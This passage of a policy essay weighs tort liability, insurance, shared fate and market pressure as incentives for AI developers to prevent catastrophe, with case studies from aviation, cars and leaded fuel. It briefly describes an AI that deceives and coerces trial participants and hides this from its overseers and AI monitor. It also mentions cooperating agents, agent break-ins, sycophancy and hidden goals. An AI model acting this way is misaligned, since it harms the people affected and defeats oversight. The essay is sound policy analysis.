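In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) doubts that a shortage of assets is the main problem. He asked which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many startups probably could not. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. More developers can therefore pay $20 billion than when he wrote, but that sum is only a five-hundredth of $10 trillion.

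Trout also asked whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. His guess is no. He thinks the race for customers, and the leaders' belief that its winner will shape humanity's future, matter more to them than the size of a possible judgment. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research.)

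### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil accepts that nobody can collect compensation after a large enough catastrophe, because the developer would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer exist. He would therefore make developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that they have been running a larger risk. Courts would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it recruits people by deception and coercion and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so their compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is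 an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

The $2 billion is the right charge only if every developer that takes such a risk ends up in court. If one in ten did, each would expect to pay $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion to bring the expected payment back to $2 billion. If one in a thousand did, the award would have to be $2 trillion, and a developer worth $1 trillion would be judgment-proof again.

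Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if developers expect few near misses. This seriously limits its use against hidden misalignment, because a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage leaves no earlier victims who could sue. The proposal also covers only some misuse, because a plot that police stop in time injures nobody.

In the discussion of his summary, Weil also acknowledged that developers might work to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would award large punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The rule is sensible, but a jury would find it hard to apply to a system that its own developer doesn't fully understand.

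Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises further objections. Basing punitive damages on a catastrophe that never happened would be new in American law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and juries' estimates of that risk could vary wildly. Developers might decide that their money is better spent on good lawyers than on safety research.

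Weil agrees that the legal obstacles are large. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so he thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislation could also warn developers before the first accident, which a court can't do. He defends relying on risk estimates by arguing that every policy on AI risk depends on one, and that a jury has at least seen how a particular system failed. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers regulators, because they have to estimate the same risk earlier and with less information, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate accurate.

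Ramakrishnan's objection applies to liability in general. A developer that investigates its own risks creates evidence that victims can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits discourages it from looking or publishing what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic both published unflattering accounts of their agents' break-ins in 2026, and METR's investigators could work inside OpenAI only because the company let them in. If $2 billion had depended on what such a report revealed, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against it. Strict liability would reduce the problem because victims would not need to prove carelessness. But the punitive award would still depend on evidence about the danger, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

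### Insurance and the nuclear model

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could release a model only if it found an affordable policy or persuaded its investors to set aside enough money instead. The developer would then pay for the risk as soon as the model was in use, without waiting for a near miss.

Few companies would buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 in Shavell's example insures himself against $100,000 of liability, 70% of his premium covers losses he would never have had to pay. Requiring insurance by law solves that problem but may make companies less careful. Shavell found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) that required insurance tends to make companies more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't,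 because the insurer then pays for their mistakes. Insurers may not be able to observe how careful AI developers are. OpenAI's own staff took weeks to understand that its agents were cooperating, and an outside insurer would probably have known less.

The insurance industry is also too small to pay for the worst cases. By Trout's figures, no company has more than about $20 billion of cover, and American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost about nine times that surplus.

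Trout still thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents, because customers and competition already push developers to prevent everyday ones. An insurer gains nothing if its client wins the race to build advanced AI, so it can demand the same minimum precautions from every developer. Precautions against a $20 billion accident may also prevent some larger ones. But competing insurers sometimes charge too little to win business. Trout would therefore encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, because each would then pay for the others' accidents.

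Nuclear power offers a model for handling losses that private insurers can't cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American nuclear operators to buy insurance up to a limit and capped their liability at that limit, so the public bears most of the cost of a worse accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes similar rules for AI. The developer alone would be liable for certain critical accidents, whether or not it was careful, but only up to a cap.

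A legal cap on liability seems likely to make developers less careful, though the paper argues that it may change little because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. That is true if the cap is close to what the developer owns. But with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, a $20 billion cap would cut the expected loss of a company worth $1 trillion from $10 billion to $200 million.

Weil wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst accidents so that they will look for a way to prevent them. He rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that the law on nuclear plants can concentrate on compensating victims because regulators know how to make a plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

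Trout sees a different flaw in the nuclear scheme. The government charged each plant a fee for covering its larger losses, but it based the fee on the plant's maximum power output, so an operator paid the same however well it trained its staff. He proposes that AI developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on the estimated risk. Because the developer would pay in advance, it wouldn't matter that it could never pay for the catastrophe afterwards. For a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $100 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion could just about afford that, though it might prefer to make the system safer first.

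The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. To discourage lying, the government would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts as a group predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest. But honest experts can still disagree widely, as the reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI did. If experts disagreed as much about a training run that might do $10 trillion of harm, the fee could be anything from $2 million to $7.7 trillion, depending on whom the government believed.

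### The law at the end of 2026

None of these proposals is yet the general rule in the United States, where ordinary tort law still governs most harm from AI. Ramakrishnan lists several 2025 suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service, and says such cases mostly concern harms like suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. A federal court in Florida let most of the claims in one suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go forward. These cases test whether courts will hold developers responsible at all, but because a company can pay for a single death, they don't test whether liability can deter a catastrophe.

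Lawsuits may clarify the law less than their number suggests. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that most tort cases end in dismissal or a settlement, which leaves later courts without a ruling to follow. He also warns that uncertain liability can drive insurers away. In the 1980s, it left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to buy it at all.

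According to Trout, insurance brokers in late 2025 expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, but more insurers were excluding AI from their contracts. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI. Policies also almost always exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

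Legislators can also reward good behavior with protection from lawsuits. Haykel (2025) calls this the carrot in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, where the stick is ordinary liability and the net is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers that met their standards, and given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. This bargain makes sense if the certifiers can recognise dangerous misalignment, but otherwise it removes a penalty for developers whose systems are still dangerous.

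Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Reuters reported in September 2026 that an official had confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was conducting an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

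The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, goes further. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured by a defective system doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. It also keeps the developer fully liable to the victim when a defect and someone else's act together cause the harm. That narrows the difference in liability between misalignment and misuse, provided a court accepts that weak safeguards are a defect. But the directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and it can't make a bankrupt company pay.

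The EU's AI Act adds fines for makers of general-purpose models who break its rules, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of $70 billion would risk a fine of $2.1 billion. That is small beside an expected loss of $100 billion, but regulators can impose it before anyone is hurt and while the company can still pay.

### Whether developers fear for their own lives

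Rohin Shah was optimistic about developers partly because a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. Unlike the threat of a lawsuit, this shared fate doesn't depend on a court, an insurer or a near miss to motivate developers, so it could in principle lead them to look for misalignment that no customer has noticed.

However, a developer's chief executive can take full account of his own death and still accept a risk that is absurd for humanity, because he has only one life to lose. Suppose he thinks that releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that he would give up $1 billion to save his own life. His expected loss is $10 million, which is less than he might gain from a successful product. If the lives of all eight billion people are worth $10 million each, humanity's expected loss is $800 trillion.

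He may also believe that the risk is much smaller. At 0.01 percent, it would be about equal to an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year, which most people accept without much thought. Trout thinks overconfidence is common among the founders of AI companies. He also mentions the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize is the most likely to win it. Similarly, if ten people make honest but imperfect estimates of the risk, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to start a company.

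Competition can give even an executive who fears dying in a catastrophe a reason to hurry. He may think that his company's system carries a 1 percent risk of extinction and that a less careful competitor's carries 2 percent. If finishing first would stop the competitor from building its system, going ahead halves the risk he faces. But if both companies build their systems anyway, the total risk rises to about 3 percent, and he would have been safer staying out. His decision depends on which outcome he expects, and he has a financial reason to believe that finishing first would stop the competitor.

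The best reply is that these calculations underrate how much people fear dying. Very few billionaires would take a 1 percent chance of death to become richer, and most also have children they want to protect. Researchers share this fear. A developer depends on a few hundred of them who would be hard to replace, and any of them can resign or warn the public. This is a good reason to think developers would stop if their staff saw clear evidence of a fatal flaw.

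Shared fate is less reassuring when the evidence is unclear. Trout collects statements by the industry's leaders about how badly AI could go. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Both kept building more capable systems. They may not have meant these statements literally, or may have thought that their own companies reduced the danger. Either way, believing the risk is high has not been enough to make them stop.

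Shared fate also does little to prevent a catastrophe that most people survive. If a disaster killed a million people at random, a developer's employee would have about a one in 8,000 chance of dying. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks but assigned most responsibility to developers and governments. If such a disaster caused $10 trillion in damage, a trillion-dollar developer would bear a tenth of the cost, and most of its staff would expect to survive.

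Shared fate gives developers a reason to prevent extinction from misuse as well as from misalignment, because an engineered pandemic could kill their staff as easily as a misaligned system could. It favors work on misalignment only if misalignment is more likely than misuse to kill everyone, or if developers think they can do more about it themselves. The second condition seems easier to meet, because a developer can change how it trains its own models but can't prevent a terrorist from using someone else's.

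## What other industries show about producers' incentives

Companies in older industries have also sold products that could kill many people, and their records show when producers fixed deadly defects before being forced to. Commercial aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX, the General Motors ignition switch and leaded gasoline differ in who suffered, how soon the harm appeared and whether anyone could trace it to its cause. These cases can illustrate how correction works, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails because all four are famous.

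### Commercial aviation

Airline travel has become about 40 times safer in half a century. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk halved roughly every nine years.

Airlines and manufacturers had good reasons of their own to want this. A crash is immediate and public. It destroys the airline's plane, kills its crew and customers, and leaves wreckage that investigators can usually use to find the cause. The British company de Havilland built the world's first jet airliner, the Comet, but metal fatigue caused two Comets to break up in flight in early 1954. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, only weeks before Boeing's larger 707, which outsold it many times over.

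Regulators also contributed much to the fall in aviation deaths. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground already existed, but many airlines had not bought it. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it on large airliners. A separate federal agency investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States, whether or not the manufacturer wants an investigation. Commercial pressure and strict regulation together reduced deaths, and it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

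### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 more.

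Boeing had received warnings years earlier. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds, and the pilot judged the result "catastrophic". In 2013, Boeing staff decided not to present MCAS as a new function because they feared higher costs, more scrutiny and more pilot training. In 2016, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA inside the company asked about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which later caused both crashes, but he did not pass his concerns to the FAA. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* summarizes the committee's finding that Boeing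 changed neither the design nor the training to deal with slow reactions.

Customers helped create this problem. Airlines wanted a plane their existing pilots could fly with little retraining, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training. Boeing was also hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model. Buyers pushed for a feature they could see, and this reduced safety, which they could not check. Users' approval similarly helped produce GPT-4o's flattery.

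The plane kept flying after the first crash, even though an FAA analysis a few weeks later estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already stopped it from flying. The American grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing put its costs at more than $18 billion.

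The criminal case cost Boeing much less. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Of that sum, $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the families of the dead. Three years later, two days before the agreement expired, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by a lawyer for the families, reports that prosecutors then found Boeing had broken its promises. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal.

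The new administration dropped the demand for a guilty plea in 2025. Boeing instead agreed to pay the families another $444.5 million, pay a $243.6 million fine and spend $455 million on its own safety and compliance programs (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors defended the deal by saying a jury might have acquitted the company (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, although he disagreed with the decision to drop it. He had earlier said that Boeing's conduct might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history. In May 2026 an appeals court refused to reconsider the families' challenge (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

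The 2025 deal came to about 6 percent of what Boeing said the grounding had cost by early 2020. Commercial losses can therefore hurt a manufacturer far more than a court does. But regulators caused most of those losses by grounding the plane, which they did only after 346 people had died.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002 General Motors approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's own specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could turn it while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the steering and brakes became harder to use, and the airbags stopped working.

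GM sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with the faulty ignition switch. Customers and car reviewers soon complained about stalling, but GM treated this as an inconvenience. In 2014 an inquiry that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas found that staff had failed to connect the stalling with the airbags, and so for years did not understand that they had a safety problem. In 2005 managers rejected a repair that would have cost about a dollar per car. The following year an engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which made newer cars safer but made the cause of the earlier accidents much harder to find. In 2007 the federal road-safety agency considered investigating why airbags in these cars had not opened, but decided against it.

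A lawsuit exposed the defect. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued. An engineer working for their lawyer took apart an old switch and a newer one and found that they differed. GM began its recall in February 2014, about a decade after the first complaints, and extended it to 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, and GM paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case.

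Correction was difficult here even though the victims were mostly GM's own customers and their passengers. The 124 deaths among 2.6 million cars amounted to one for every 21,000 cars, spread over ten years, and there are many other possible explanations when a car leaves the road at night. No owner or dealer was likely to see a pattern. Even after the scandal, customers did little to punish the company, and its American sales rose by about 5 percent in 2014.

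### Leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline made drivers' engines run more smoothly, but everyone nearby breathed the lead. GM researchers discovered the additive, tetraethyl lead, in 1921, and it went on sale in Ohio in 1923. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens more fell ill at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey that made the additive. Newspapers covered the deaths widely, some cities banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925.

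The suspension lasted about a year. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good reason for a ban but recommended further research. The industry funded most of that research for the next four decades. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than preindustrial people did. Neither he nor the scientists who later linked lead to lower intelligence in children depended on the companies.

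Regulation ended the use of lead in gasoline, partly through limits on other pollutants. To meet those limits, most new American cars from 1975 had catalytic converters. Lead ruins a converter, so drivers of these cars had to buy unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency also reduced the lead content of gasoline in stages, and a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 73 years after leaded gasoline first went on sale. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

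Customers had almost no part in this. A driver who switched to unleaded fuel would have paid more and still breathed other drivers' lead. The makers of the additive and their children breathed it too. Thomas Midgley, who discovered the additive's use in engines, took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. The following year he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe. Sharing the risk did not make him cautious, though a slow poison that most people survive is a weaker test of the effect of shared risk than a threat of immediate death would be.

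### Whether customers make lawsuits unnecessary

Scholars disagree about how much these corrections depend on courts. Steven Shavell, who described the judgment-proof problem, argues with Polinsky in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that courts are often unnecessary because customers and regulators already give the makers of many widely sold products enough reason to be careful. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90 percent in 1996 after contaminated juice killed one person and made 60 ill. Volvo has been able to charge more for its cars because buyers think they are safe. Studies of private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine found that lawsuits did not measurably improve safety. For every dollar that victims receive, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

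One example is a case of misuse. In 1982 somebody poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and seven people died. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent. The manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging, and the share recovered to 24 percent by the end of the year. A criminal had caused the deaths, but the manufacturer had a strong commercial reason to prevent another poisoning because the victims were its customers. So the usual claim that companies have little reason to prevent misuse depends on whether the victims are their customers.

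Customers can also punish a producer for a fault its product doesn't have. Audi's American sales fell 69 percent after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated by themselves, but a government study later attributed the acceleration to the drivers.

Polinsky and Shavell limit their argument in two ways that matter for AI. They expect a weak response from customers when harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace, which describes the GM switch well. They expect almost no response when the victims are strangers, so they think the case for liability is stronger there. A pizza parlor probably won't lose business if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians, as it would if it poisoned its customers. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. Oil prices were rising, so Exxon may still have lost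 some customers.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that this argument requires proof that lawsuits work but not that markets or regulators do. Few good studies exist, so their failure to find a clear effect means little. Some research suggests that liability does have an effect. In interviews that Eads and Reuter published in 1983, executives of large firms said that liability affected their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave them no clear idea of what to change. Customers also learn of a danger late. Defective Firestone tires had probably killed several hundred people before the company recalled them. Lawsuits, news reports and regulation reinforce one another, so without lawsuits the other two might work less well.

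Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that they did not want to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They also point out that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study in which liability reduced the number of accidents. That is a fair point about the average product, but the GM case shows the reinforcement that Goldberg and Zipursky describe, because a family's lawsuit gave reporters, Congress and regulators the evidence they had lacked.

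The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* adds that courts may judge new risks more harshly than familiar ones, which could discourage new products even when they are safer overall.

Goldberg and Zipursky also explain why aviation is a poor guide to other products. The technology that lets a plane fly is much the same as the technology that keeps it from crashing, so a manufacturer can't sell a working plane without also working on safety. AI resembles aviation to the extent that making a model useful also makes it safe, but a developer could sell a useful model that had a hidden goal.

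### Share prices after recalls and fines

If a recall costs a company $100 million and its shares lose $500 million in value, investors probably expect customers to leave. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that shareholders lost much more from drug and car recalls than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of significant losses, so investors may treat most car recalls as routine.

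Studies that distinguish between victims suggest that companies' reputations suffer more when they harm customers or investors than when they harm third parties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. Investors apparently expected the companies to pay the penalties but not to lose customers. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined British financial firms that the regulator had punished for misconduct. Firms that had wronged customers or investors suffered reputational losses worth nearly nine times their fines, while those that had wronged third parties suffered none.

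These results support the distinction between the pizza parlor's customers and the pedestrians. They cover only discovered misconduct, none of it close to a catastrophe, so they probably overstate how well the market punishes hidden faults.

### Where misuse and misalignment fit

The table compares the four cases with minor and catastrophic forms of each AI risk. The AI rows describe typical incidents, and some will differ.

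| | Who suffers most | When the harm appears | Whether people can trace it | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crashes in general | Airlines, crews and passengers | At once | Usually | Customers, investigators and regulators |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Airlines, crews and passengers | 17 months after the first passenger flights | Yes, from flight data | Regulators, after a second crash |
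| GM ignition switch | Buyers and their passengers | Over about ten years | With difficulty | A lawsuit, then press and regulators |
| Leaded gasoline | The public | Over decades | Only by studying many people | Independent scientists and regulators |
| Minor misalignment | Customers | Within days | Usually | Complaints and lost sales |
| Catastrophic misalignment | The public | Possibly after years of good behavior | Perhaps not beforehand | Would have to come before the harm |
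| Minor misuse, such as fraud | Mostly third parties | Days to months | Often not to the AI model | Account bans and police |
| Catastrophic misuse | The public | After secret preparation | The attack is obvious, the model's part less so | Would have to come before the harm |

A customer whose AI model deletes his files can protect himself by switching to a competitor, as buyers of the contaminated juice could. Switching would not protect him from a catastrophe. A nervous passenger could avoid the 737 MAX by flying on an Airbus, but someone who switches to the most careful AI developer can still die because of a less careful one. The risk of catastrophic misalignment therefore gives customers little reason to pay more for a safer model, even though a catastrophe would kill them as well as strangers. Drivers had the same problem with leaded gasoline.

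Catastrophic misuse belongs in the same group, because most of its victims would also be outsiders. The industrial record therefore gives little reason to expect customers to reduce catastrophic misalignment more than catastrophic misuse, or the reverse. The record does support the argument from incentives in the case of minor misalignment, but minor misalignment doesn't determine how the risks rank.

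When harm appears quickly and can be traced to its source, that can partly make up for the lack of angry customers, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. Leaded fuel took decades to phase out because nobody could trace a particular child's poisoning to a particular gallon.

### Learning from accidents

Yann LeCun's comparison with turbojets assumes that engineers can learn from failures, and in all four cases they had many to learn from. Suppose a technology has 20 serious faults, 19 that would each kill a few hundred people and one that would kill everyone, and engineers find each fault only when it causes an accident. If the accidents happen in random order, there is a 50% chance that the one that would kill everyone is among the first ten. Halving risk every nine years would be a great success by aviation's standards, but it might still be far too slow for such a technology.

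Studying only industries that still exist also makes learning seem more reliable than it is. Passenger airships never recovered from the Hindenburg fire of 1937, so people don't usually cite them as an example of engineers gradually making a dangerous machine safe.

Aviation offers the most hopeful example, because it learned from near misses as well as crashes. Weeks before the TWA crash in Virginia, a United Airlines crew nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system that lets crews from every airline report such mistakes, with some protection from punishment. AI developers could share near misses in the same way, and they can learn a great deal when an AI system tries something dangerous in a test, without anyone being killed.

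But people have to recognise a near miss and describe it properly. On October 28, 2018, the day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the system, and they landed safely. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, the captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next morning's crew took off without knowing about them.

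## How much is spent on each risk

People who rank misalignment as the largest AI risk often point out how little effort it gets, while governments spend billions of dollars a year on police, intelligence services and health agencies. Spending on AI safety has grown quickly since 2024. The size of the remaining gap depends on which jobs count as work on misalignment and which as work on misuse.

### Grants, government institutes and developers' staff

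Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, AI security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its biosecurity grants are much smaller but have also grown, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026.

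These are commitments, which can fund several years of work. For example, Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years, and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two. Much of the money committed in 2026 will therefore pay for work in later years.

Manifund, which makes AI safety grants itself, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

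Some of this money pays for work against misuse. The second-largest entry is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its program includes model safety and protection against biological and cyber threats. The Foundation had not published a list of these grants by November 1, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to each risk. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that plans to give up to $100 million, lists preventing AI misuse among its aims.

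Government AI institutes work on both risks too. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute (AISI), and Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. AISI tests models' safeguards by attacking them and also studies whether people can control the models, but its starting budget doesn't show how much went to each. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which Manifund describes as a pooled fund of more than £27 million backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities.

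Outsiders have to guess at developers' own spending. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that less than 5 percent of staff work on safety at each of five large developers, with the lowest share below 1 percent. These figures are rough because Arb used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry in the review. The safety teams also cover both misalignment and misuse. Anthropic has one team that tests its models' alignment and another that handles trust and safety, while xAI's teams mostly deal with misuse, judging by their names.

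A small share of staff can still cost a lot. If a developer employs 5,000 people at $1 million each per year, a safety team with 3 percent of the staff costs $150 million a year, not counting computing power. That is more than twice what Coefficient gave to biosecurity in 2025.

### Health agencies, police and the weapons treaty

Spending against misuse is much larger, at least if it includes everything that would help defend against an attack. In fiscal year 2024, Congress gave about $2.8 billion to three programs that develop, buy and store medicines and supplies for health emergencies. Britain budgeted about £1 billion for counter-terrorism policing in the year to March 2025. Neither figure is a national total, because other American agencies pay for biodefense research and Britain's intelligence services have their own budget.

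The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gets very little money by comparison. It has no organization to carry it out, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The chemical weapons treaty has one, with about 500 staff. The BWC has only the support unit, which organizes meetings, collects members' yearly reports on their laboratories and helps countries put the treaty into effect. In 2022, members agreed to enlarge the unit from three people to four.

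The Biological Weapons Convention's annual budget was just over $2.1 million in 2024, according to the introductory guide *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention*. Individual countries sometimes add to it. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) records a grant of $4.5 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, for work on the treaty in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific over about three years. Per year, the grant is about half the size of the treaty's budget.

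Members have had trouble even discussing the regular budget. They had not discussed it properly since 2022, according to CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings. Their annual meeting in December 2025 opened and closed on the same day after Russia raised procedural objections (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

The table puts the main estimates together.

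| What the figure counts | Amount | Year | Source | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly misalignment** | | | | |
| Coefficient's grants for AI safety, security and field-building | $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Measured, as commitments |
| The same grants a year later | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Forecast |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Over £27 million | By 2026 | Manifund | Reported total |
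| People who adjust models until they behave as intended | Over 500 | 2025 | Arb Research | Guessed |
| **Both risks** | | | | |
| Thirteen AI safety funders | About $1.85 billion | 2026 | Sum of figures from Manifund | Partly guessed |
| Safety staff at five developers | Under 1 to under 5 percent of all staff | 2025 | Arb Research | Guessed |
| British AI institute | £100 million to start | 2023 | British government | Budget |
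| American AI institute | Up to $10 million | 2024 | US Congress | Budget |
| **Mainly misuse and outbreaks** | | | | |
| Coefficient's biosecurity grants | $65 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Measured, as commitments |
| Three American health-emergency programs | About $2.8 billion | 2024 | US Congress | Budget |
| British counter-terrorism policing | About £1 billion | 2024–25 | British government | Budget |
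| Biological Weapons Convention | Just over $2.1 million | 2024 | *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention* | Budget |
| The treaty's support unit | 4 staff | 2025 | BWC Implementation Support Unit | Agreed number of posts |

### What counts as work on misalignment

The 500 people in the table do what Arb calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model until its output is what people want. Most of the industry pays for this work because it produces models that follow instructions and that customers want to use. If it counts as alignment, developers spend heavily on it. At $1 million a person, the staff alone would cost $500 million a year, more than Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025.

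Arb lists the assumptions behind this approach, including that a model would find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that training a model to do what we want will also teach it to avoid what we don't want. If both are true, the 500 people are reducing the risk of a catastrophe as they improve the product. Otherwise, some of them may be teaching models to look well behaved. People who disagree about what causes dangerous misalignment will therefore disagree about how much developers spend on preventing it, even if they use the same payroll figures.

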